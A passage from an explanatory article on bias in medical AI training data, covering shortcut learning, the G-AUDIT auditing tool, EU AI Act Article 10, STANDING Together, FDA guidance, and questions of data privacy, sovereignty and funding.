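| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin type | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height has nothing to do with cancer, but it can reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. If one clinic supplies most of the cancer images, a model can learn to use height as a shortcut for predicting cancer, and more images from the same clinics will preserve that shortcut. The developer would do better to look for images of benign lesions from that clinic and of cancers from the others.

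The score of zero for skin type means that skin type did not help predict which lesions in this dataset were malignant. It is not evidence that the dataset has enough images of dark skin, because G-AUDIT does not test for that.

Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much a shortcut could matter by adding an artificial mark to the training images and linking it to the label about as strongly as the real attributes were. When they reversed the link in the test images, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was always visible and a real link would seldom reverse completely.

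Another test of the tool used 5,201 passages from clinical notes, and the task was to recognise stigmatising language about patients. For two of three types of language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But about 95% of the children's-medicine patients were Black, and all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, so a model that relies on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

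G-AUDIT can examine only recorded attributes, and it assumes the labels are correct. Race may get a high utility score because doctors miss more cases in Black patients or because there is a real difference in disease. Experts also have to judge whether a cue is legitimate. Age, for instance, can be a good reason to suspect cancer.

None of these tools can detect an illness that was never recorded, so a developer who suspects missed diagnoses still needs to have some patients examined.

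### What Europe requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for the data used to develop "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many medical ones. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the place and setting where the system will operate. Developers have to document where the data came from and how they labelled them, look for gaps, and check for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination.

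These requirements do not yet apply. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation delayed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing their data obligations. These systems include software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

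Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law also leaves developers to work out what a sufficient check for bias would be. Requiring representative and error-free data would not be enough. The cost algorithm could have met that requirement, because its data included thousands of Black patients and its spending figures were accurate. A less prominent part of Article 10 addresses the problem more directly by requiring developers to state what their data are supposed to measure. A developer who had to state that insurance payments measure health needs might notice the mismatch.

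### Voluntary standards and US rules

STANDING Together is a voluntary set of recommendations on documenting and using health datasets. According to the University of Birmingham's *Biased health data is a mirror of society*, more than 350 experts from 58 countries worked towards agreement through repeated questionnaires. The recommendations promote openness about a dataset's limits and set no quota for any group, partly because the relevant groups vary by country. Participants from more homogeneous populations in Southeast Asia cared less about ethnicity than about income and employment, and some European countries have historical reasons not to record ethnicity.

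Joseph Alderman, one of the project's leaders, also says that better data collection would not solve everything, because accurate data can reflect unequal care. The recommendations can help developers see this, but they are voluntary.

The US FDA's principles for good machine learning practice call for data that represent the intended patients. Gulamali and colleagues consider this insufficient, because the choice of label can still introduce bias. The agency's draft guidance on AI devices goes further and covers the source of the correct answers, the collection sites and results by subgroup. It was still a draft in May 2026, when Ran Chen, a consultant, used it as a basis for *Medical Device AI Bias Testing and Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). Practice is well behind the guidance. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a finding that only 46.1% of the FDA's public files on AI devices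 gave detailed performance results.

| Rule or standard | Representation | Labels | Collection sites | Performance by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 (not yet in force for high-risk systems) | Required | Developers must document labelling and limit errors | Data must suit the place of use | Bias checks required, but no set measure |
| STANDING Together (voluntary) | Document who is missing | Document known limits | Document the data's origin | Recommended |
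| FDA draft guidance (not binding) | Recommended | Explain how the correct answers were decided | Describe the sites | Recommended |

Other US rules cover an algorithm's effects rather than its data. *Addressing AI Algorithmic Bias in Health Care* (2024) discusses federal rules against discriminatory outcomes from AI. The US health department issued one in 2024, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, to stop health care organisations from discriminating through clinical algorithms. Such a rule applies whether a gap comes from missing patients, a bad label or a poor threshold, but it does not specify which of these a hospital should fix.

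In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) describes a narrowing of federal requirements and argues that hospital leaders should respond by demanding information from vendors before buying a tool. Runquist provides a checklist, model contract clauses and criteria for keeping race as an input. Large health systems may have the bargaining power to make these demands, but small ones often do not. Runquist proposes a lighter version of the process for small systems and for hospitals that serve mainly poor patients.

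The political climate has made new federal requirements less likely. When the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, called for equity-focused standards for medical AI in December 2025, The Herald (2025) noted that the federal government was cutting back diversity programmes and that critics saw race-conscious policies as discrimination.

### Privacy, consent and who benefits

Collecting more data from an underserved group puts much of the burden on its members, who give up some privacy. People in small groups are often easier to identify because few others share their age, ethnicity and home district. But a developer who leaves those details out cannot check whether the model works for these groups. The AI Act as passed in 2024 allowed developers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

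Asking for consent does not settle what data to collect, because some people have good reasons to refuse. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting a disadvantaged group specifically for its data raises ethical concerns, given a long history of mistrust. They hope that measuring bias openly will help build trust, but they did not test this.

Seastedt and colleagues accept some risk to privacy from sharing data because groups missing from the data may get worse care. But sharing can also cause harms other than loss of privacy. For example, a company could use perfectly anonymous records from Uganda or India to build a product that hospitals there cannot afford.

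*From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* addresses this second harm by arguing for local control, in which the institutions closest to patients decide how to collect data, who may use them and how to share the benefits. It distinguishes this from data localisation, which only dictates where the data are stored. A foreign company could satisfy a localisation rule by keeping the data on a server in Delhi, without giving Indian hospitals any say over them.

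Local control of data doesn't have to reduce sharing. India's MIDAS programme published its 1,000 images of oral lesions under a licence that forbids commercial use, and people downloaded the set 738 times in its first month on the national AI platform. Seastedt and colleagues would have little reason to object to that arrangement. Their position conflicts with local control when local institutions refuse access or set conditions that a large international database cannot meet. Developers might then get data from fewer patients in the groups that are missing from existing datasets.

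The evidence on each side is incomplete. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a review in which local oversight improved compliance with local ethical norms and sped up regulatory approval, but it offers no comparison showing that locally controlled data produce fairer models. It also says that curating data is expensive and that nobody has established the financial return. Its suggestions for funding include development loans, charitable grants and a small levy on AI-assisted tests.

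Funders can also pay for results instead of the amount of data. The same article describes an English award scheme that releases its final funding only if a model meets accuracy and fairness targets on a national set of Covid-19 chest images. Developers can collect more data, change the label or improve the model to meet these targets. However, if the labels in the test set are wrong or biased, a model could meet the targets without being accurate or fair.

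Testing a model on local data also requires far less access to the data than training on them. One consortium has shown that outside evaluators can audit models for diabetic eye disease using encrypted uploads that do not expose individual patients' data. A hospital in Kampala that would never send its records to a foreign developer could still find out whether the developer's model works for its patients, and its own doctors could check the labels first.
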